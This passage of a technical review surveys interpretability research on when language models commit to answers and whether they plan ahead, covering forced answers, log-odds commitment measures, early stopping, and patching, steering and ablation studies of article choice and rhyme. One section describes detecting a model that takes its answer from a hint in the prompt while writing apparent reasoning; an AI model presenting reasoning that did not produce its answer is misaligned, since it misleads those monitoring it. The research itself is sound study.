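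A method that takes less compute is to interrupt the response, append a phrase such as "the final answer is", and see what the model writes. This measures what the model can produce without further reasoning, whereas free completions measure how predictable the outcome is. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 correctly in 99 runs out of 100. Before it has written any steps, about 99% of free completions will end in 408, because they include all the work it has yet to do. If it has to answer immediately, it may give 408 only half the time. Free completions can therefore have low entropy even when the model has not worked out the answer, as with the parity that Tele-Lens could not decode until the count was complete.

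### Why continuing a greedy run proves nothing

Restarting a greedy run always reproduces its original answer, because the restarted model picks the same most probable token at every step. Zhang and colleagues prove this by induction.

Suppose that halfway through a response, the next word is "so" with probability 51% and "but" with probability 49%, and that "so" always leads to the answer "yes" and "but" to "no". A hundred greedy restarts from that point all give "yes". A hundred sampled completions give "yes" about 51 times, and the answer still has almost 1 bit of entropy. The greedy restarts agree because of the decoding rule, and they would also all agree if the probability of "so" were 99%.

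Forced answers avoid this tautology because the added phrase changes the text. Calculated answer probabilities also avoid it, because they include alternatives that greedy decoding never chooses.

### The finite-answer theory

Zhang and colleagues calculate the probabilities of a fixed set of answers without sampling. For each answer $a$, they list the phrases $V(a)$ that express it, such as "Verdict: yes". The answer's score at a complete state $S$ is

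$$s(a)=\ln\sum_{y\in V(a)}p(y\mid S),$$

where $p(y\mid S)$ is the probability that the model writes the phrase $y$ next. Dividing each answer's probability by the total gives a distribution over the listed answers. With two answers, a single number determines it, the log-odds

$$\delta=s(\text{yes})-s(\text{no}),\qquad \tilde P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta}}.$$

Let $\delta_t$ be the log-odds after $t$ tokens and $a_t$ the answer they favor. The *answer onset* is the first token at which a parser can identify the final answer $a^*$ in the text. The *commitment time* is the earliest point before the onset that meets three conditions:

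- the favored answer $a_t$ equals the final answer $a^*$
- the margin $|\delta_t|$ is at least a threshold $\gamma$
- the favored answer does not change again before the onset

The *lead* is the onset minus the commitment time, in tokens. The main threshold was $\gamma=2$, which corresponds to a probability of 88.1%. If the splits in the table above were such answer probabilities, 80/20 (log-odds 1.39) would fall below the threshold and 99/1 (log-odds 4.60) would exceed it. The margin only has to reach the threshold once, so a later drop to 51% would not cancel the commitment.

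The calculation is exact, but it covers only an answer given immediately. In the middle of a response, the probability that the model writes "Verdict: yes" next might be nine in a million, and the probability that it writes "Verdict: no" might be one in a million. The theory converts these to 90% and 10%, although the model would almost certainly write something else first.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on short templates with greedy decoding. In the parity task, the model fills in two partial sums, the total, whether the total is even or odd, and finally the verdict. Two variants change the wording of the prompt or replace "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". A fourth task asks which of two sums is larger. They later repeated the experiment with stricter control of the output format:

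| Task | Runs | Mean answer onset | Mean lead | Mean lead in the stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 43.1 tokens | 17.4 tokens | 3.5 tokens |
| Parity, other prompt wording | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Parity, other answer words | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

Commitment came before the verdict in all four tasks, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the format. A few long leads raise the averages, and the median lead in the three parity tasks was only 9 or 10 tokens. In the parity template, the line before the verdict states whether the total is even or odd, so part of the lead can be text from which any reader could infer the answer. A parser that accepted this line as an answer would have measured a shorter lead.

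The log-odds track the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. In the comparison task, the model gave the wrong answer in 10 of the 64 runs. In eight of those runs, it committed to the wrong answer a mean of 18.6 tokens before writing it. In the other two, it did not meet the commitment criterion.

A probe can recover the log-odds from one hidden state, but it does not transfer well between prompts. On the reworded parity task, a probe trained on the same wording made predictions that had a correlation of 0.950 with the true log-odds. The correlation was 0.444 for a probe trained only on the other two parity tasks and 0.947 for one trained on all three. The states therefore contain the information under every wording, but the direction that encodes it differs. A simple correction for differences in average and scale did not help.

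Steering had little effect. At the strongest setting, pushing the hidden state along the fitted direction moved the log-odds the intended way in 68% of cases, but by only 0.115 on average. The typical distance to the point where both answers are equally likely was 2.58. The favored answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and no generated answers changed in a small test.

### Looking back versus deciding during the run

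The commitment time depends on the final answer and on everything the model writes before it. Nobody can know either while the response is still in progress.

Looking back from the final answer also produces a lead when nothing has settled. The two-state chain described earlier switches symbol with a constant probability of 0.1 per step. If we take its last symbol as the final answer, the run of matching symbols before it is nine steps long on average. A retrospective lead is therefore evidence of settling only if it is longer than ordinary persistence would produce.

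Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that uses only the positions up to the current one. It stops when the margin reaches 2 and the favored answer has been the same at the last three positions. In the three parity tasks, the answer at that point matched the final one only 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In the comparison task, where the preference changed less often, it matched 95% of the time. Rules tuned on other runs, which also required a minimum progress through the template, were right for 90% to 100% of new runs in the stricter version. Commitment can therefore be detected as it happens in these simple templates, but finding a commitment time in retrospect does not guarantee this.

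Longer reasoning shows the same difference. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded when the answer last changed. On Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks. The forced answer never changed in 98% of cases where the model had to select a tool, but in only 19% of problems with a numerical answer.

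Many of the changes were brief, so for an online measurement, Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only after it has appeared several times in a row. This reduced the average number of changes counted in numerical problems from 7.15 to 1.64, but no fixed number of repetitions guarantees that the model will keep the answer.

In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested how safe it is to treat such repetition as a signal to stop. In one mathematics problem, the forced answer was 37 ten times in a row, but the model went on to reach the correct answer, 46. In 736 of 1,500 runs, the forced answers agreed at some point but later changed. Stopping at the first three agreeing answers without signs of hesitation would have given 50.5% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the completed runs.

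Requiring more agreement only partly solves this. A rule that waited for 12 agreeing answers saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of its stops (216) were on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of these, the model would have corrected a wrong answer, and in 16 it would have abandoned a correct one. At a token saving of 28%, a rule based on the model's confidence in a trial answer lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the best rule based on agreement. The probability of an answer thus contains information that repeated agreement does not.

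### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, define commitment by a jump in confidence. They cut a model's reasoning after each sentence, keeping the prompt and the reasoning up to the cut fixed. They then close the reasoning and add a phrase to prompt the model for its answer. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that most increases the probability of the model's top answer.

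In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to jump rather than grow steadily. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning tokens, depending on the data set, and after only 13% to 23% of a Gemma 4 model's.

The way runs were selected makes a jump more likely to appear. Scalena and colleagues excluded runs in which the model was right without any reasoning, and runs in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Every remaining run therefore had a substantial rise, and runs in which the model was committed from the start were missing. The definition also uses confidence in whichever answer is most probable at each point, so the largest jump could be to an answer that the model later drops. That did not happen in their test on a set of competition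 problems, where cutting the reasoning at the boundary always reproduced the final answer.

They then altered numbers in the reasoning. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later reasoning has little effect on the answer. But the two tests also differed in how much intact reasoning the model had. When they altered the later numbers, they left the earlier reasoning intact, but when they altered the earlier numbers, they removed the later reasoning that might have corrected the errors. The results show that the text up to the boundary is enough to produce the answer, but they don't rule out that the later text could change it.

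The percentage of its reasoning that a model completes before committing to an answer also depends on how long it continues afterward. In *Concise-9B* (2026), a model designed to reason more briefly committed to its answer after a median of 56% of its reasoning, against 36% for the comparison model. Its percentage was higher because it stopped sooner after reaching its answer.

### Self-commitment latency

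Shen, Wang and colleagues (*Self-Commitment Latency*, 2026) measured how early a model commits to an answer to detect when it takes that answer from a hint instead of working it out. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 50 school mathematics problems, once normally and once with the correct answer in the prompt. Every 30 tokens, they made the model answer immediately, sampled five answers, and compared them with its final answer. The *self-commitment latency* is the share of its reasoning the model has written when at least four of the five answers first match the final one.

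Median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. Latency distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878. The AUROC rose to 0.931 on the 40 problems that the model solved both with and without the hint, so wrong answers do not explain the difference.

The prompt, including the hint, stays the same at every check. A model that has to answer immediately can copy the number from the prompt, even if it would otherwise solve the problem independently. The latency shows that the hint made the answer available early, but it does not establish that the written reasoning was irrelevant.

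A first match of four in five is also weak evidence of commitment. If every forced answer has a 50% chance of matching, at least four of five match 19% of the time, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten checks is 87%. This definition also does not require the answer to stay the same afterward, as Zhang and colleagues' does. Shen and colleagues also report the average share of non-matching answers over the whole response. One lucky check affects this average much less, and the average separated the conditions slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.904.

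### An answer before the reasoning?

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation in the other six. Repeated sampling thus shows a strong preference at the start, without access to the model's activations.

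To look for this preference inside the model, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 runs that recommended walking, compared with 4 of 23 sets of activations from unrelated prompts. But it also answered "walk" for 5 of the 6 runs that recommended driving, so its answer did not predict which option a run would recommend.

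This method doesn't disturb the run, because Jo kept the complete generated text fixed and read the activations afterward. Instead, the question to the oracle forces the choice. Even when the activations included the recommendation, the oracle named it in only 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, but in 11 of 16 when asked to choose between walking and driving.

The evidence that the answer came before the *reasoning* is weaker than the title suggests. The readings just before the recommendation come after any reasoning the model wrote first. At the start of the response, the oracle answered "walk" for only 6 of the 16 runs, and the increase from there to just before the recommendation was not statistically significant.

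### What forcing an answer disturbs

Scalena and colleagues call the phrase that forces an answer a "soft intervention", because it may make a model settle on an answer it would otherwise have kept questioning. Mo and colleagues measured this effect by applying two different phrases to the same partial reasoning. The phrases produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a run and 16% of the time in the final third, so many early answers depend on how the phrase is worded. The effect was much smaller in the simple templates of Zhang and colleagues, where scoring the bare answer word instead of the full verdict line left the favored answer unchanged in 89% to 100% of positions.

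*VERS* (2026) compared several ways to proceed after four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning the agreed answer gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 percentage points lower than letting the model continue reasoning. Ending the reasoning at the same point but letting the model write an ordinary answer gave 49.4%, 3.9 points lower than continuing. Much of the accuracy lost by stopping early therefore came from using the forced answer instead of letting the model write an ordinary one.

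Forcing can also fail to elicit an answer that the model could give earlier. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, forced answers while the model added four- and six-digit numbers. In runs that ended correctly, the model could often give the right sum immediately after the prompt. Accuracy fell sharply once the written calculation began and recovered near the end. Dalton suggests that a half-finished calculation can make the model more likely to give an intermediate result.

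Free completions from sampled runs would not show such a dip. The probability of a run's final answer cannot fall on average as the run continues, because more text can only add information about the outcome. The dip therefore probably reflects what the model can answer on demand, rather than a period when the outcome became less certain.

Dalton also measured when the forced answer became correct and stayed correct. For every combination of model and problem length, at most 18.8% of runs had reached this point halfway through the reasoning, and at most 44.4% had reached it after 80% of the reasoning. *Settle* (2026) reports much earlier points for competition mathematics. Among runs that settled on the correct answer, the medians ranged from 19% to 32% of the way through the reasoning. Therefore, no single fraction of a response marks commitment across tasks.

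### Readable, favored and irreversible

An answer is *readable* if a probe or another reader can extract it from the model's state. It is *favored* if it currently has the highest probability, and it is *irreversible* if practically no continuation would lead to a different answer. An answer can have any one of these properties without the others.

In a greedy run, the answer is irreversible from the first token, even if no available probe predicts it better than chance. If sampled completions split 80/20 between two answers, the leading answer is favored but not irreversible. The car-wash runs that ended in "drive" have two possible explanations. The model may have favored walking until just before its recommendation, or the oracle may have read an option that the model had already rejected. Sampling completions from the points where the oracle was applied would help distinguish them.

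Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found a related gap in models that reason through a series of vectors instead of written words. The output could favor one answer at an early step, before the internal representations settled on one. An output that favors one answer is therefore not enough to show that the competing answers have disappeared from the state.

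With random sampling, an answer is almost never strictly irreversible, because the model could always write that it has made a mistake. Researchers therefore have to choose a tolerance. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of completions change the answer, they need about 300 completions that all keep it.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) sampled 16 completions from each of ten points in failed solutions to competition problems. In the examples it presents, the success rate was high at early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low. This suggests that recovery is difficult after a certain point, but even 16 failures out of 16 are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) resampled from just before the first error. On some problems the new completions also failed, but on others some were correct, so failure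 was not yet inevitable at that point.

Another way to measure reversibility is to count how often the preferred answer changes from one check to the next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) did this for agents choosing among four moves. The chance of a change at the next check fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. The paper estimated that only 37% of decisions stabilized before the text first named a move as a decision.

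## Interventions: whether encoded future information is used

To find out which part of a model's hidden state leads to its later words, researchers change part of the state while the model is running and check whether the later text changes. A probe can find an answer in the hidden states, and output probabilities can show that the model favors it, but neither method identifies which part of the state leads to the later words.

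### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Suppose one prompt contains a line of verse ending in "fright", and another contains the same line ending in "fear". Researchers save a hidden state from the "fear" run, insert it at the same layer and position in the "fright" run, and let the model write the next line. If the new line rhymes with "fear", the inserted state carried information about the rhyme that later computation used. Patching replaces the whole vector, so it can show which layer and position hold the information, but not which part of the vector holds it.

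Steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden state $h$. A common choice is the difference between two averages,

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{target}}-\bar h_{\text{original}}),$$

where each average covers many lines with one rhyme and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A change in the output shows that the model responds to this direction, though a strong push can create values that never occur in normal runs.

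Ablation instead removes something, usually by setting it to zero. Researchers often ablate features, which they find with a *transcoder*. This is a network that imitates part of a layer using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature by the texts that activate it most. If switching off a feature makes a later word disappear, the model was relying on that feature, but if the word stays, the model may have had another way to produce it.

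Each of these tests can mislead on its own, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, control patches from unrelated states, and prompts not used to form the hypothesis.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen turn their definition of latent planning into two conditions that interventions can test. For an input of $n$ tokens, the model must have a representation of a word or concept $t$ that

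1. causes the model to write $t$ at some position $n+k$, with $k>1$ (forward planning), and
2. causes it to write words before $t$ that make $t$ fit (backward planning).

For example, a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital is called.

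### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" gives a very short test of both conditions. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 such descriptions, which another language model generated and they checked by hand. Of these, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". Always answering "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured recall separately for each article.

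All the Qwen-3 models tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" rose with model size and exceeded 0.8 only in the 14-billion-parameter model.

They then looked for features of the coming noun that were active on the last word of the prompt. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the correct article and multiplied them by five where it had not. Zeroing the features lowered the probability of "an" where "an" was correct, and amplifying them raised it sharply. Neither had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default. As a control, they repeated both interventions on equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally made the choice worse, but amplifying them did not improve it.

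Noun features such as "accountant" affect the probability of "a" or "an" mostly through other features, including ones that promote those words. Hanna and Ameisen tested for a direct effect by changing the noun features while holding all other features fixed. This made the effects much weaker, and amplifying the noun features did harm as often as it helped.

The results for other kinds of agreement varied. In sentences such as "there is 1 dog", the larger models chose the verb correctly, and ablation again hurt their performance. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb. For Spanish articles, the models had few features for the coming noun, and interventions had little effect. In ten Chinese sentences, swapping the noun features changed the preceding measure word as intended in 20% to 52% of cases, and this rate generally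 rose with model size.

These experiments support both conditions, but only for two tokens ahead. They also fit the breadcrumbs account of training, since a representation of "accountant" directly improves the prediction of the next token, "an".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the same choice in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first found a direction in the models' word vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They fitted it only to words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", but it also correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, including "hour" and "university".

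Next, they trained a linear map, adapted from *Future Lens*, to predict the noun from the hidden state just before the article. In late layers, its top five predictions included the noun about 90% of the time. They then used the map in reverse to translate the sound direction into a direction in that hidden state. Setting the state's value along this direction to the average for the other article flipped 84% to 90% of the models' article choices. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the map's top five predictions included the noun 82% of the time, compared with 45% for randomly selected positions, and the same intervention flipped 86% of article choices.

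The flips are strong evidence that this direction controls the article but weaker evidence that the predicted noun controls it. Steering worked only in the final layers, where the hidden state is about to become a prediction of "a" or "an". A direction that encoded only the choice of article could produce the same flips. Kim and Lee caution that they have not identified the exact computation. Their experiment also doesn't test whether the representation causes the model to write the noun, which the first condition requires.

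Small models succeeded in Kim and Lee's test but failed in Hanna and Ameisen's because the two studies selected their examples differently. Kim and Lee kept only passages where the article and the following word were both the model's top predictions, so their results describe what happens when a small model chooses correctly but don't measure how often it does.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse allows a test over a longer span of text, since a poet may choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the best-known result, from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

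Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end with "habit" and changed the earlier words to suit it. When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the line could end in "green". This intervention worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word in 70% of cases.

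The 70% figure concerns the first condition. The evidence for the second is mainly examples of varying quality. The earlier words set up "green" in "Upon the meadow's verdant green" but hardly do in "who tried to be helpful and green." Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

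Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behavior in Qwen-3 models using 985 opening lines. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and those of a different rhyme by 7. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without this change, they produced the intended rhyme about 60% of the time. This is moderate evidence of forward planning.

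The researchers tested backward planning by removing the last word from each second line and having the model supply it again while they steered toward the new rhyme. If the model had written toward that rhyme, the line written under steering should have made the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line did. Both lines made it about equally easy to reach. Without steering, the model completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed the line's wording, but the new wording did little to prepare for the new rhyme.

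Their analysis of the features suggests a simpler procedure, in which the model writes most of the second line without regard to the rhyme. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line for the sound to match. Some lines did show planning over a few words. For example, a "night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". But when Hanna and Ameisen steered with such features in children's stories, at most 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the feature's word and had wording adapted to it.

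### Why two studies of rhyme disagree

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan?*. They found forward and backward planning in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen-3 models. Steering the hidden state at the first line's last word produced the new rhyme about as often as the models produced the intended rhyme without steering, except in the models that rhymed worst.

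The test of backward planning gave the model only the second line, without its last word. For example, a model might see "And stood for years, enduring every" and have to supply the next word. If it wrote "trick" more often than expected by chance, without the first line to show that a rhyme with "brick" was needed, the second line itself must have led toward that word. Lines written normally passed this test in every model, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at close to the normal rate.

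This difference in method may largely explain the opposing conclusions. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line was still visible and steering continued. Both lines could reach the new rhyme with that help, which may have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues' test isolates the wording, so it is more sensitive, but it counts any hint, including one in the last two or three words. A model that looks up the rhyme near the end of the line and then writes a short phrase to fit would pass.

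It is also debatable whether steering at the first line's last word changes a plan, since the second line must rhyme with that word. If steering causes the rest of the model to process "brick" as "pain", the rhyme changes just as it would if someone had edited the prompt. Steering at the line break is more informative, because the rhyme word comes earlier and any information the line break holds about the rhyme must have been copied or computed there. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

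### Decoding without use at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) directly compared whether future information can be decoded at this position with whether the model uses it. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Each model completed 1,200 couplets, and linear probes were trained on 1,000 of them to predict the word that would end the second line, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probe was clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this accuracy gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

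The rhyme is partly predictable from the text, since anyone who reads "fright" can expect "night" or "light". The probe's success therefore does not show that the state predicts the rhyme better than the text does. The probe could also succeed because the model uses attention to copy the previous word's sound to the line break, whether or not later computation uses the copy.

To test for use, Ma and Rui patched hidden states between five pairs of prompts, including one pair ending in "fright" and "fear". They sampled 20 completions per pair and counted how many matched the rhyme of the inserted state. The table gives this share when they replaced the states in all layers at one position:

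| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which patching the line break clearly redirected the rhyme. When layers were patched one at a time, the share redirected peaked at 0.63 in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78. The interval is wide because the shares for the five pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. The peak is also biased slightly upward because it is the highest of 62 layers, but the 67% in the table involves no choice of layer.

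In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controls the rhyme depends on the layer. Patching the last word redirects the rhyme in early layers, but around layer 30 this effect drops sharply and the effect of patching the line break rises. By then the line break has received the information, and the model uses it from there to produce later words. Steering gave the same result. When Ma and Rui steered the line break in layers 30 to 40, 85% to 95% of completions had new rhymes. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering also worked at the last word but not at the line break.

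They traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and saved these heads' outputs at the line break. Inserting just those outputs into an unmodified run redirected the rhyme in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Inserting the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect.

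Rhyming in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B is the clearest case so far of strong decoding without measured use at the same position. A probe can read the rhyme at the line break, but replacing all the activations there almost never changes the rhyme the model writes. Both models apparently still retrieve the rhyme from the last word of the first line, where the patch leaves the stored keys and values intact.

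Even for Gemma-3-27B, the patching experiment alone does not establish latent planning. It shows that later computation uses rhyme information encoded at the line break, but that information could be the sound to match rather than a particular word. Ma and Rui also did not test whether it shapes the words between the line break and the rhyme. Maar and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. In the same model, they found that steering at the line break gave similar results on their planning measures to steering the last word.

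### What a failed intervention leaves open

A patch can fail to change the output even when the model uses the information the patch replaces. Suppose the last word of the first line adds 9 nats to the log-odds of the original rhyme over a new one, and the line break adds another 4. Patching the line break turns its +4 into −4, which leaves 5 nats in favor of the original rhyme. The model still chooses the original rhyme over the new one 99.3% of the time, so the patch would seem to have failed if we only counted rhymes, but measuring the log-odds would show that they fell from 13 to 5 nats.

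This kind of redundancy does occur. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information flows directly from the last word to later positions, bypassing the line break, which would explain why steering the line break is slightly less effective in the Gemma models. Ma and Rui found that patching any single attention head had no measurable effect and patching the top three together had almost none. If they had stopped there, these heads would have seemed unimportant, but patching five redirected 46% of the rhymes.

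Later components can also make up for a change to earlier ones, so an ablation may have little effect even if the model normally relies on the ablated component. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) mention this self-repair as a complication for any method based on reasoning about downstream effects.

To test whether the line break makes a hidden contribution in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, one could patch it while preventing later words from attending to the last word of the first line. If the new rhyme then appeared, the information at the line break would be usable but normally overridden or redundant. If it did not appear, there would be stronger evidence that the information can be decoded but is not used.

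A null result also applies only to the positions the researchers changed. Ma and Rui's results rule out a large effect at the line break for their five pairs of prompts, but not planning at other positions or in other tasks.

### When a successful intervention misleads

A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point out that interventions often create states that the model would never produce by itself. For example, if all natural states lay within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) would give (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the origin.

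Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the model. But it may activate a pathway that normal inputs never use, and that pathway may happen to produce the expected output. The researcher would then wrongly attribute the output to the model's usual mechanism.

Liu and Chen measured this risk by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, so any effect had to come from an intervention. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successes depended on them. In one task, they tested a method that searches for the most effective direction to patch, and 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through the most detectable types of added pathway. A patched state's distance from natural states was a poor way to identify these cases.

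In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units working outside their normal range. The share was about 30% in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B for one type of search on a grammar task. That search could not use the directions most likely to hold the genuine signal, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary patching. Checking each unit's range may miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

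Some planning experiments are more exposed to this problem than others. Ma and Rui inserted whole hidden states from real runs, so each vector was natural by itself, though its combination with the rest of the prompt was not. In control runs at the last word, inserting zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence almost never produced the new rhyme. Kim and Lee moved the state along one direction, and only to a typical value. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied features by up to 7, and Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues used factors of up to 15. When such a strong push succeeds, it shows that a feature *can* determine the word, but it is less convincing evidence that the feature normally does. Ablation results, such as the drop in the probability of "an", help show that it normally does.

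### Should "planning" require causal evidence?

Dong and colleagues say a model is planning if a probe can predict its coming response, while Hanna and Ameisen require evidence from interventions. Ma and Rui use separate terms, calling a position "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the later word there unusually well, and "causally active" if patching it redirects the output.

The rhyme results support requiring interventions. At least six of the 14 models had a signal at the line break that a probe could read clearly, but only one measurably used it there. If probe results were sufficient evidence, all six would count as planning at that position, including models whose output hardly changes when the signal is altered.

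There are some good arguments against requiring causal evidence. Interventions miss information that the model holds in several places, and can activate mechanisms it does not normally use. They also do not settle every dispute. Maar and colleagues required causal evidence, as did Hanna and Ameisen, but the two groups still disagreed about backward planning in Qwen-3. The causal question may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast a model's output, because a reliable probe is useful even if the model does not use the information the probe detects.

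The second condition also excludes cases that many people would call planning. A model might select "fox" at the start of a sentence and still write "a small, curious fox", because "fox" doesn't require different words before it. An intervention could show that an early representation determines the animal, even though the preceding words give no sign of it. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this would be forward planning without latent planning, so a study that finds no backward planning has not ruled out that the model selected the word early.

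These objections are reasons to report the two conditions separately and to treat failed interventions cautiously, but probing still cannot replace testing what produces the model's words.
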